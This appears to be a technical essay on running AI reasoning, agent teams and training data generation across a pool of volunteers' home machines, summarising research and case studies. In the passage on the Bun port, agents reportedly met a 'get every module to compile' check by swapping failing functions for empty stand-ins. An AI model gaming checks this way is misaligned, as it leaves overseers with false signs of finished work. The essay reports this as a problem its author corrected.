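If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 2%, 100 attempts give an 87% chance of at least one success, and 149 attempts give 95%. A pool of 149 machines can make all 149 attempts at once.

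Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) measured how coverage grows as attempts per problem increase to as many as 10,000. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 82.9% coverage with 100 attempts and 98.44% with 10,000.

The formula overestimates coverage when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose p is still 2% on average, but the model has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. A hundred attempts then solve 98% of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is 49% instead of the 87% the formula gives. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows the same effect in real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves a MATH problem 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. The measured rates for each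 problem give only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

Difficult problems also explain why coverage grows slowly later on. If every problem had the same p, the unsolved share would shrink exponentially. Iyengar shows that when many problems have a p close to zero, the unsolved share shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), where α depends on how many such problems there are. In the *Large Language Monkeys* results, the unsolved share fell from 17.1% after 100 attempts to 1.56% after 10,000, a factor of 11 for a hundred times as much computing. This corresponds to an α of about 0.5.

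Having volunteers run different models may not avoid this. A second model raises coverage only if it does better on the problems that the first one still fails, and models often fail on the same ones. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B on individual MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

### Finding the right answer among the attempts

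Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone still has to find that attempt. This requires a verifier, which is a test, program or person that can determine whether an answer is right. Suppose 100 agents each propose an explanation for a missing payment in a ministry's accounts, and two of the explanations are right. Without a verifier, a reporter can't tell which two.

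Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, needs no verifier. It works when the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 1,000 attempts is almost always wrong. More attempts make the vote more likely to pick the model's most common answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

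Voting therefore levels off early. *Large Language Monkeys* tested voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers, and found that both levelled off after about 100 attempts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts on MATH, the method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41%, while coverage rose by more than 15 percentage points.

Many questions need far fewer than 100 attempts. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, gave four small models up to 128 attempts at each question in seven sets. Accuracy on most questions peaked with few attempts, and on some it fell towards zero as the number rose. In 78 of 84 combinations of model, question set and selection method, the average question needed less than half the number of attempts that gave the best overall score. The team trained a small predictor to choose the number for each question in advance,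 which cut time and memory by more than half and changed accuracy by less than 2%. Choosing in advance suits a pool because the organiser can send out all the attempts at once.

For tasks such as writing software, a program can test each attempt directly, but it may pass some wrong answers. If one picks at random among the attempts that the verifier accepts, Iyengar gives the chance of ending up with a right answer as

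(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ),

where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p). Here τ is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. One attempt is both right and accepted with probability a, and accepted at all with probability s. The second factor is therefore the chance that the verifier accepts something, and a/s is the chance that an accepted attempt is right. More attempts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change a/s, which sets a ceiling. With p = 2% and τ = 90%, the formula gives:

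| Wrong answers accepted | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 81% | 95% |
| 1% | 16% | 61% | 65% |
| 5% | 13% | 27% | 27% |

The verifier's errors make little difference with ten attempts but largely determine the result with 1,000. Because 98% of the attempts are wrong, most of those that pass are wrong even if the test accepts only 5% of wrong answers.

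Rejecting right answers is a less serious fault in a verifier than accepting wrong ones. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out that one can make up for rejected right answers by generating more attempts until the verifier accepts a right one, but extra computing cannot separate the wrong answers it accepts from the right ones.

A pool could have several AI models judge each answer, but the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A vote among judges lowers the ceiling if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

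Iyengar's own method measures how often the model and the verifier are right on a small set of tasks with known answers, then uses the formula to allocate the rest of the budget. Across seven benchmarks, it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Every fixed rule in the comparison, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. An organiser could do something similar by having people check a sample of attempts before sending out thousands more.

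### Searching for software flaws

A pool could look for security flaws in the open-source software that journalists and activists depend on, so that its developers can fix them before an attacker uses them. Runs can cover different files or examine the same file many times, and one confirmed flaw is useful even if every other run finds nothing. The search also has no urgent deadline, unlike defending a network in real time.

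*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes an automated search for faults in Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Bun's developers test the parts that read files by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see which ones cause a fault. By early July 2026, about 100 billion runs had led to around 15 proposed fixes. A language model reproduces each fault and writes the fix, which people then review. The reviewers had little to check because the software filtered the runs first. The developers also completed 11 rounds of security review with an AI tool from Anthropic, but Sumner doesn't report how many flaws these found or what they cost.

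Fuzzing runs are ordinary computing and cost far less than agent runs. An agent that reads code and reports suspected flaws also creates more work for people. Suppose a program has 2,000 files, 50 of which contain a flaw, and agents examine each file ten times. If a run finds a flaw 20% of the time when there is one and reports a non-existent flaw 5% of the time, the 20,000 runs would find about 45 of the 50 flaws and produce about 1,000 false reports. At $1.84 per run, the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the runs would cost about $37,000. If each false report took an hour to reject, rejecting them all would take one person about six months.

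These rates are invented, but they show why the developers of a small project might not welcome help from a large pool. The organiser can reduce the burden by requiring each report to include an input that makes the program crash. A volunteer's machine can then confirm the crash before anyone reads the report. A person still has to assess flaws that don't cause a crash, such as a missing check on who may read a file.

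### Teams that share a task

Agents that share a task may have to exchange results while they work. Coordination is a bigger obstacle than the network, because the agents exchange only text but have to write and read messages and wait for one another.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared teams with single agents in a study that they published in December 2025 and revised in 2026. They tested five arrangements:

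- A single agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their outputs together.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out the work and checks the results over several rounds.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate for several rounds to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, and its members can also send messages to one another.

The researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, testing nine models on four of the benchmarks and eight on the other two, for a total of 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. They kept the tools and instructions the same throughout. They also matched the total budget, at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, so the agents in a team had to share what a single agent could use alone.

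| Benchmark | Success rate of single agents | Relative change with a team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent), −19% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in a crafting game | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Centralised teams made the largest gain in financial analysis, where they raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative increase of 81%. The average change across all benchmarks and types of team was −0.3%.

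An example from the crafting game, which is based on Minecraft, shows what goes wrong. To make a wall out of diorite, a type of stone, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe, move six blocks onto the crafting grid and craft the wall. A centralised team split the job among three agents. One looked up the recipe, which takes only an instant. Another checked which materials were available, although every agent could already see them. Only the third did any crafting. Their messages to each other used tokens that a single agent could have used for planning.

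Financial analysis is easier to divide. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, and didn't get far with any source. In a centralised team, one agent examined news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third assessed the effect on the company's operations. The lead agent then combined their findings.

On software repair, three of the four types of team lost 2 to 5%, and the fourth, independent agents, lost 15%. Kim and colleagues think teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks, because there is less to gain and coordination still uses tokens. Single agents were above that level on software repair, but well below it on web research and command-line tasks, where teams gained little or did worse. The threshold is therefore only part of the explanation.

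Kim and colleagues also gave each benchmark a score for its difficulty and how much its steps depend on one another. Financial analysis scored 0.41 and the crafting game 0.42, so the score can't explain why teams did so well on one and so badly on the other. They attribute the difference to how easily the tasks divide, which they judged by reading the agents' logs. This is plausible, but rests mainly on a close comparison of two benchmarks.

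Using a pool to run a larger team doesn't solve the problem. Single agents took an average of 7.2 turns per task, compared with 26 to 28 for centralised and decentralised teams and 44 for hybrid ones. A curve fitted to these results predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. In tests with up to nine agents, performance eventually levelled off or fell as teams grew.

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This figure is an estimate, based on the logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53.4% for single agents to 63.0% for independent ones. These results are not evidence against repeated attempts with a verifier, because the program joined the independent agents' outputs without a vote or a check.

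The study's formula for predicting performance explains about 37% of the variation among configurations that were not used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the measures of coordination add very little. But the full formula picked the best arrangement for 87% of new configurations, compared with 54% for a formula based on the model's ability alone.

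The results for software repair and command-line tasks are less certain than the others because each set had only 20 tasks. The margin of error for a single configuration is about 20 percentage points, so the small losses on software repair could be due to chance. The study also used models from 2025. It gave a team the same total budget as a single agent, but in a pool of volunteers' machines that would otherwise be idle, each member of a team could have a full budget of its own. The study doesn't show how such a team would perform.

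### Large coding projects

Two software projects in 2026 gave teams of agents far larger budgets. Anthropic employees ran both projects with the company's models, so the accounts of them are a company's descriptions of its own product. They are still useful because they describe what went wrong as well as what worked.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Each agent chose its own tasks, without a lead agent to assign them, and claimed a task by adding a text file to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the software that managed the shared code made the second one choose another.

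At first the work divided easily, because the compiler failed hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to get a different open-source program to compile. The agents got stuck when they moved on to compiling the kernel of the Linux operating system, which was effectively one giant test. All 16 agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes, so the team achieved no more than a single agent would have.

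Carlini helped the agents make progress again by using GCC, an established compiler that could already handle the kernel. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault lay outside that selection. If it didn't, the script could switch more files back to GCC to narrow down the cause. Agents with different selections could now fix different faults at the same time. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler handled two particular files together, and finding those pairs took an extra search.

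The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can build a working Linux kernel, though it relies on GCC for one step on ordinary PC processors. The programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Towards the end of development, new features often broke old ones. Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, was generally impressed by the code.

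The port of Bun was larger. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows to translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust. This took 11 days and about $165,000 worth of tokens, with up to 64 agents working at once. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

The parallel work required a good deal of preparation. Sumner spent three hours discussing with the model how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and wrote the results up as a guide. The agents also recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. Sumner then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. These steps kept the agents' translations consistent without the agents having to consult one another.

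The first full attempt still went wrong within two minutes. One agent set aside unfinished changes in the shared code, another restored them, and a command then wiped out uncommitted work. The machine's disk was too small to give every agent its own copy of the code, so Sumner banned the commands that caused the collisions and divided the agents among four copies. Each volunteer's machine has its own disk, so a dispersed pool could avoid this problem, but it would still have to combine all the agents' changes and test them together.

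The agents could not fix errors in parallel until the code had clear module boundaries. Sumner wanted to split the Rust version into about 100 modules, but some of them had circular dependencies. Once the agents had removed these, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and a script grouped them by module and file for the agents to fix. The script ran the compiler only at the start of each round so that the agents didn't delay one another.

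The next stage used Bun's existing tests, which didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On Linux there were more than 60,000 tests, with about 1.4 million checks. Each failing test became a separate task for an agent, and the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Two other agents reviewed each change, seeing only the change and looking for reasons it might be wrong.

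The agents sometimes satisfied a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get every module to compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He changed the reviewers' instructions to reject such workarounds. Even after every test passed, the new version had 19 known faults that the old one didn't, all since fixed. One came from a temporary value an agent left in the code, which reduced the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Willison (2026) found the version number of an unreleased Bun in his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which supports Sumner's claim that the port was already in everyday use.

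A pool of home machines could generate text fast enough for a project like this. The agents wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, or about 730 per second. Split evenly over 64 machines, that is 11 tokens per second each, which a recent gaming card running a 27-billion-parameter model can easily generate. Each machine would also have to process about 100 new input tokens per second, a modest load. However, its agent's working history would still have to fit in the card's memory.

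The model's ability is a bigger obstacle. Sumner used a version of Claude Fable 5 that Anthropic hadn't yet released. In Carlini's compiler project, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a compiler that passed large sets of tests but couldn't compile any large real program. Claude Opus 4.6 was the first model to write one that could. If the models that fit on gaming cards are one to two years behind the best closed ones, they would reach Opus 4.6's level between early 2027 and early 2028.

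Until then, volunteers would do better to choose smaller projects that already have thorough tests. For example, they could add support for new document formats to an open-source program that journalists use to search leaked files. Each format can be a separate module, and volunteers can test it on sample files with known contents. A legal brief would be much harder to divide, because its sections have to support a single argument and no program can test whether a judge will accept it.

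## Reasoning that has to run in order

A model that works out an argument usually writes its reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A school problem may take a few hundred tokens, but *Parason* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites hard problems that took hundreds of thousands or even millions.

A single chain of thought is the hardest kind of job to spread over a pool. The model computes each token from all the tokens before it, so no machine can start on token 10,001 until token 10,000 exists. The job's span therefore equals its work. *ThreadWeaver* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra hardware can't easily shorten the wait. Splitting the model over several homes makes the wait longer.

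However, a problem may not need the long chain of reasoning that a model writes for it. Several short chains might work as well, or parts of the long one might be independent of each other.

### Problems with no known shortcut

Machines can add 1,000 numbers in ten rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on, instead of keeping a running total in which each step depends on the last. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* that many important problems can't be rearranged this way. They use Sudoku to illustrate the difference. A player can fill in many blanks of an easy puzzle independently, but each blank in a hard puzzle depends on others, so the player has to work through a long series of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but extra players speed up only the easy ones.

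Their formal definition uses circuits. Imagine a device made of simple switches in layers, where all the switches in a layer work at once and each layer waits for the one before. The number of layers is then the span. Liu and colleagues call a problem parallel if some circuit solves it under two conditions as its size N grows:

- The number of switches in a layer grows no faster than a fixed power of N.
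- The number of layers grows no faster than a fixed power of log N.

For a million inputs, log₂ N is about 20, so a circuit whose depth grows with the square of log N has roughly 400 layers. Liu and colleagues call every other problem inherently serial.

One example is Rule 110, a row of cells that are each either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours, so eight rules cover every case. The cells of one row can be divided among many machines, but each row depends on the row before. Nobody knows how to find the millionth row in a few hundred rounds, and most theorists believe it can't be done. They believe this because Rule 110 can simulate any computer program, so a general shortcut for it would also be a shortcut for every other step-by-step computation. The same is true of colliding billiard balls, which can also be arranged to act as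 a computer.

Language models benefit from writing out their reasoning because they have a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive steps they can do before producing a token. When a model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, it can do more steps by passing through all its layers again. Widening the model lets it do more at each step but doesn't add steps.

Nobody has proved that inherently serial problems exist among those solvable in a reasonable time, though Liu and colleagues, like most theorists, assume they do. They also hypothesise that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial. Their definition concerns the worst cases, and they acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice, or give an approximate answer that is good enough. The definition also describes what happens as problems grow without limit, so it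 can't be used to predict whether a particular question about a contract needs 5,000 tokens of reasoning or 500,000.

### Many short chains against one long one

*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studied whether a vote among many short chains of reasoning can replace one long chain. It used puzzles about connections in a network, which resemble the search for the owner of a shell company.

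Suppose there are two separate rows of companies, in which each company owns the next, and each company's record shows only its immediate neighbours. An investigator knows the company at the start of one row and has to decide which of two other companies is at its far end. If each row has L links, L − 1 look-ups are enough to answer with certainty. With (L − 2)/2 or fewer, the findings fit both answers equally well, so any method is right exactly half the time. For L = 20, 19 look-ups are enough, while nine or fewer are no better than none. Taking a vote among a thousand chains of thought that each stop after nine look-ups is therefore no better than guessing.

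The proof treats each step in a chain of thought as one look-up. Mirtaheri and colleagues call this a heuristic and say that it has no direct theoretical backing. Another of their theorems doesn't need the heuristic, but it rests on an unproven assumption about computational complexity. If that assumption holds, and the length of each chain stays fixed while the network grows, a vote among the chains is hardly better than guessing, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the network's size.

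A solver may fail even with more look-ups than the shortest route requires. Mirtaheri and colleagues show this with bridge graphs, in which each junction has a short and a long route to the next, and sometimes a dead end. A solver that can't see ahead has to guess at every junction. They prove that when chains are somewhat too short, the number needed for voting to work grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

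They also trained small models from scratch on bridge graphs. Some learned only from examples of the shortest route, and these models did about as well as a solver that picks an unexplored exit at random. With d stages, that solver finds the shortest route with probability

1 / (3 × 4^(d−1)),

because there are three exits at the first junction and four at each later one, counting the unused route back. The formula gives:

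| Stages | Chance that one short chain succeeds | Short chains needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 in 48 | 143 |
| 5 | 1 in 768 | 2,300 |
| 10 | 1 in 786,432 | 2.4 million |

Even these numbers hold only if a verifier can recognise the successful chain. A model trained on complete searches, including wrong turns and backtracking, solved every five-stage puzzle with a single longer chain.

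Three open models with 32 billion parameters (Qwen3-32B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and s1-32B) showed the same pattern on a two-stage puzzle. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do better than chance, partly because they first described their general approach. Adding more votes hardly helped until the responses passed that length.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found a similar limit to voting in a simpler task. They gave models a list of many five-letter words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total of the numbers as more words arrived. Without reasoning in text, even the largest models could not correctly add more than six numbers in one go. With reasoning, GPT-5, the best model at the time, correctly added 2,176.

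Sinha and colleagues tested majority voting by having Gemma 3 12B answer many times at each turn without reasoning, using as many tokens in total as a chain of thought would have used. Voting improved the results only slightly, far less than reasoning did. The test used one fairly small model, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

Both studies tested independent attempts at the whole problem, where no attempt can use what another has found, so they don't show that a pool is useless for these problems. The pool could instead divide the problem. To add up a list, each machine could sum one block. To trace ownership, the machines could look up every company at the same time and let an ordinary program join the records. Addition and finding a connection in a network are both parallel problems by Liu and colleagues' definition. But someone has to recognise the structure and write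 the program, which is easy for sums and ownership records but much harder for a legal argument.

Long chains also demand greater accuracy at each step. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects a mistake, Sinha and colleagues give the number of steps at which its chance of having made no mistake falls to s as

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to about 693 steps. A small difference in accuracy per step between a home model and a leading closed one can therefore become a large difference over a long chain. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real models correct some of their mistakes and their accuracy changes as the text grows.

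### When fresh attempts do better

Other experiments favour parallel attempts. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made three small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, reason for longer. Whenever a model produced the marker that ends its thinking, they replaced it with the word "Wait" and made the model continue.

On a set of school maths problems, forcing the smallest model to think for longer first raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 87.3%, as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens. Accuracy then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. The model's answers to the same question also became much more varied, which suggests that it was drifting away from good answers it had already found. Splitting a similar budget among independent chains and taking a vote raised accuracy by about 10% over ordinary thinking. With a budget of 16,000 tokens,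 voting was about 22% more accurate than forced thinking.

These results don't contradict those of Mirtaheri and colleagues. A school problem that the model can usually solve in 385 tokens doesn't need 16,000, so the extra length adds opportunities for error but no necessary steps. The bridge puzzle experiments cut chains off before they could finish. Forced continuation also differs from training a model to reason at length, and Ghosal and colleagues tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

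A given model therefore seems to need a minimum length of reasoning for each problem. Below that minimum, adding more votes is nearly useless. Once each chain is long enough to finish, running more attempts is often a better use of computing than lengthening the chains. Mirtaheri and colleagues expect the best mix of attempts and length to vary by problem, and say that longer chains eventually bring diminishing returns. An organiser can look for the minimum by testing a few sample questions with increasing length limits and noting where accuracy stops rising.

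*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) compared one complete chain with a vote among 32, using three models on two maths competitions and a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model and test, by 4 to 13 percentage points. It used about 32 times as many tokens, but 32 otherwise idle machines can generate them in roughly the time one chain takes.

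Al-Khalili and colleagues also tried starting the chains from a shared opening. The model writes a single opening of 2,048 tokens, a program finds the point where the model was least confident, and 32 continuations start from there. Depending on the model and the test, this used 3 to 30% fewer tokens than 32 separate chains, with similar accuracy in most cases. A pool could send the opening to its members as a few kilobytes of text. Sharing the opening would save electricity but no time, because the continuations can't start until it is finished.

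Another way to use more computing is to have a model revise its earlier answers. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, September 2026) tested three forms of revision with three models on three sets of problems. In 53.8% of runs, the model got stuck within the first four answers and kept returning to much the same one. This does no harm if the answer is right, but the paper estimates that at least 7.7% of the places where runs got stuck contained only wrong answers, although the model could have found a right one.

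With a single model, revision didn't consistently solve more problems than the same number of fresh attempts. Rance and colleagues also tried picking a model at random for each step, from the strong GPT OSS 120B and the weaker Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. This reduced the share of runs that got stuck early by 21 percentage points on average, and revision then found right answers to more problems than fresh attempts did in almost every comparison. They conclude that research on long runs should concentrate on revision. They did not test the leading closed models.

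The mixture also abandoned right answers it had found during a run more often than the strong model did alone. Rance and colleagues raised final accuracy only by relying more on the strong model as a run went on, which gained 2.2 percentage points on olympiad problems.

The three forms of revision differ greatly in how well they suit a pool. In one, the model criticises its latest answer and rewrites it. In another, it summarises its work so far and answers again. Both need a long series of calls. The third, recursive self-aggregation, keeps 12 answers at a time and writes 12 new ones, each based on a few of the old ones. Five rounds of this give 60 answers. If each call takes ten minutes, the waits for 60 answers are:

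| Method | Machines in use at once | Successive calls | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempts | 60 | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 12 | 5 | 50 minutes |
| Criticise and rewrite | 1 | 119 | 20 hours |

Recursive self-aggregation gets much of the benefit of revision with only five sequential steps, and volunteers could easily supply a mixture of models. But GPT OSS 120B takes about 65 GB at four-bit precision, so it doesn't fit on a gaming card. A pool of gaming PCs would need smaller models, and mixing two weak models gave some of the smallest gains.

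### Parallel parts inside one chain

A long chain of thought often contains passages that don't depend on one another. ThreadWeaver, which Lian and colleagues developed mainly at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, trains a model to recognise such passages as it writes. The model writes an outline of independent subtasks and pauses. A program then sends each subtask to the model as a separate request, adds the results to the text and lets the model continue. The subtasks can't use one another's output while they run.

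Ordinary models rarely write in this form, so the team had to make examples. GPT-5 rewrote existing reasoning chains from Qwen3-8B to mark their independent parts, which yielded 959 usable examples. After training on these, the model produced more than 17,000 correct examples of its own. In the last stage of training, it got its main reward for a right answer, plus a small bonus if the longest path to that answer was shorter. The longest path is the number of tokens that must be generated in order, counting only the longest thread in each parallel part.

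ThreadWeaver averaged 71.9% accuracy on six sets of maths problems, compared with 72.2% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Its longest path was shorter on every set, by factors ranging from 1.14 on AIME 2024, a hard competition, to 1.53 on Minerva Math. A factor of 1.14 cuts an hour's wait to 53 minutes if the speed per token stays the same.

Zhang and colleagues think that earlier systems missed most of the independent work. Their system, Parason, distinguishes subtasks, which must all be completed to reach the answer, from trials, which are different attempts to find a way forward. To make 24 from the numbers 6, 9, 9 and 10, for example, a model might test several combinations before it finds 9 × 10 ÷ 6 + 9. The tests don't depend on one another, so they can run at the same time.

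In an analysis of reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, trials made up more than half of the parallelisable steps for each of the nine models. The share was 65.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 76.1% for GPT-5.5. The figures for closed models are less reliable because their developers show only summaries of the reasoning. All the figures are shares of the parallelisable steps, so they don't show how much of a chain of reasoning can run in parallel.

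Parason's main result is a speed-up of about 1.7 times, which is the total number of tokens divided by the number on the longest path. This is the ratio of work to span, W/D, so no number of machines could achieve a greater speed-up. Even with a thousand volunteers' machines, the wait would be at least about 59% of the time needed to write all the branches one after another.

The measured gain on AIME 2024 was smaller. Running the branches at the same time was 1.62 times as fast for easy problems, 1.38 times for medium ones and 1.47 times for hard ones. For the six hard problems, the average wait fell from about 12 minutes to eight.

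Even this may overstate the benefit to the user. A model that writes more trials has more work to run in parallel, which raises the ratio without shortening the wait. One version of Parason had a ratio of 1.71 but an average longest path of 15,700 tokens, while ThreadWeaver had a ratio of 1.18 and a path of 13,300 tokens. That version of Parason was more accurate, at 80.4% against 77.6%, so the extra trials seem to have improved accuracy rather than speed. Another version of Parason had almost the same path length as ThreadWeaver and was slightly more accurate.

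These methods don't need a pool, because a single gaming card can run several branches as a batch and slow each one only a little. If the branches went to different homes, each machine would first have to read all the reasoning so far. At 2,000 tokens per second, reading 100,000 tokens takes 50 seconds, so sending out a branch of a few hundred tokens would waste time.

### The speed of one machine

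Since these methods saved at most about 40% of the time in tests, the wait for a long chain depends mainly on how fast one machine can write. The differences are large. A chain of 200,000 tokens would take:

| Where the model runs | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Split over eight homes | 2 tokens/s | 28 hours |
| Server with ordinary processors and gaming cards | 28 tokens/s | 2 hours |
| Good home machine | 50 tokens/s | 67 minutes |
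| Fast data-centre machine | 200 tokens/s | 17 minutes |
| Specialised hardware | 1,000 tokens/s | under 4 minutes |

The models in these rows differ in size, so the table compares waiting times, not answer quality. Adding more machines of the same kind doesn't change any of the times.

The figure of 50 tokens per second is optimistic for a chain of this length. The machine has to read the KV cache, its store of results for earlier tokens, at every step, and the cache keeps growing. If W is the size of the weights, k the size of the cache per token and BW the memory bandwidth, a chain of n tokens takes at least

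(n × W + k × n²/2) / BW

seconds. With the earlier figures for an RTX 5090 and a 27-billion-parameter model, 200,000 tokens need at least 78 minutes, and reading the cache takes up more of that time than reading the weights.

The cache would also grow to 50 GB, while the card has room for only about 13. Storing it at eight bits per value would halve it to 25 GB, which fits in a PC with two such cards. The minimum time would then be 55 minutes. A volunteer with one card needs a model with a smaller cache, or must have the model periodically summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary, which could lose a detail that matters later.

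With the smaller cache, ten machines could write ten independent chains of 20,000 tokens each in about three and a half minutes, about a sixteenth of the time the long chain takes to reach the same total. Independent chains are the better choice whenever 20,000 tokens are enough to solve the problem.

Specialised hardware gets its speed mostly from faster memory. The same 17 GB model would need a memory bandwidth of 17,000 GB per second for its weights alone to write 1,000 tokens per second one at a time, more than nine times the bandwidth of the RTX 5090. Liu and colleagues mention the Cerebras CS-3, which is built around a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps data in very fast memory on that chip. In 2025, Cerebras advertised more than 1,000 tokens per second for several large open-weight models. Speculative decoding might cut the home machine's 67 minutes to between 22 and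 33, but owners of faster hardware can use it too.

The difference in speed may not matter for a single question due the next morning. A home machine that writes 50 tokens per second can produce a chain of 1.8 million tokens in ten hours, if its memory allows. Speed matters more when a person has to read each result before asking the next question. Ten rounds of 200,000 tokens take 11 hours at home and about 33 minutes on specialised hardware, excluding reading time. A ministry's lawyers with such hardware could test and discard ten lines of argument in an afternoon while their opponents were still on their third. The opponents could rent a fast service for the long chains and leave the independent attempts to the pool, but the company running the service could refuse them.

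## Making training data, and training on it

A slightly more accurate model can follow a much longer chain of reasoning, so the members of a pool have good reason to improve the models they run. Many machines can generate the training text at once, because each piece is independent. Training on that text is harder to spread out, because each update to the weights starts from the result of the one before.

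### Worked answers from a stronger model

Developers can improve a small model by training it on a stronger model's traces, which are its answers together with its reasoning. This method is known as distillation. Generating each trace is a separate task, so a pool can divide this work as easily as it divides documents.

Prime Intellect has organised two public runs of this kind. For the first, it published 1.4 million tasks with verifiers and let anyone contribute computing. Its *SYNTHETIC-1 Release* (2025) reports two million traces from DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, on maths, coding and science. The company selected 900,000 of these traces and used them to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

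Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports four million traces from 1,253 graphics cards in three days, or about 3,200 per card. At least 736 of the cards (59%) were H100s and H200s in servers with eight cards each, so most weren't in people's homes. Prime Intellect also let contributors rent its cards and donate the time. The harder tasks went to a newer version of DeepSeek-R1, which needed either a server with eight H200s or two smaller servers joined in a pipeline. Three models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which gaming cards can run, attempted the tasks that a program could check, to measure how difficult those tasks were.

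### Learning from attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, so it doesn't need a stronger teacher. For reasoning models, one round works like this:

1. The trainer, a computer or cluster with the master copy of the weights, sends the current weights to all the generating machines.
2. Each machine writes several attempts, or rollouts, at each of its problems.
3. A checker scores every attempt, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
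4. The trainer collects the scored attempts and adjusts the weights to make the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. The trainer sends out the new weights, and the next round starts.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same problem. If r is an attempt's score, its advantage is

A = (r − mean score) / (standard deviation of the scores).

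If four of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to training. For a problem that the model solves 2% of the time, 72% of groups are wasted in this way, so filling a batch takes 3.6 times as many attempts. Harder problems therefore mainly add to the work of generating attempts, which a pool of dispersed computers does well.

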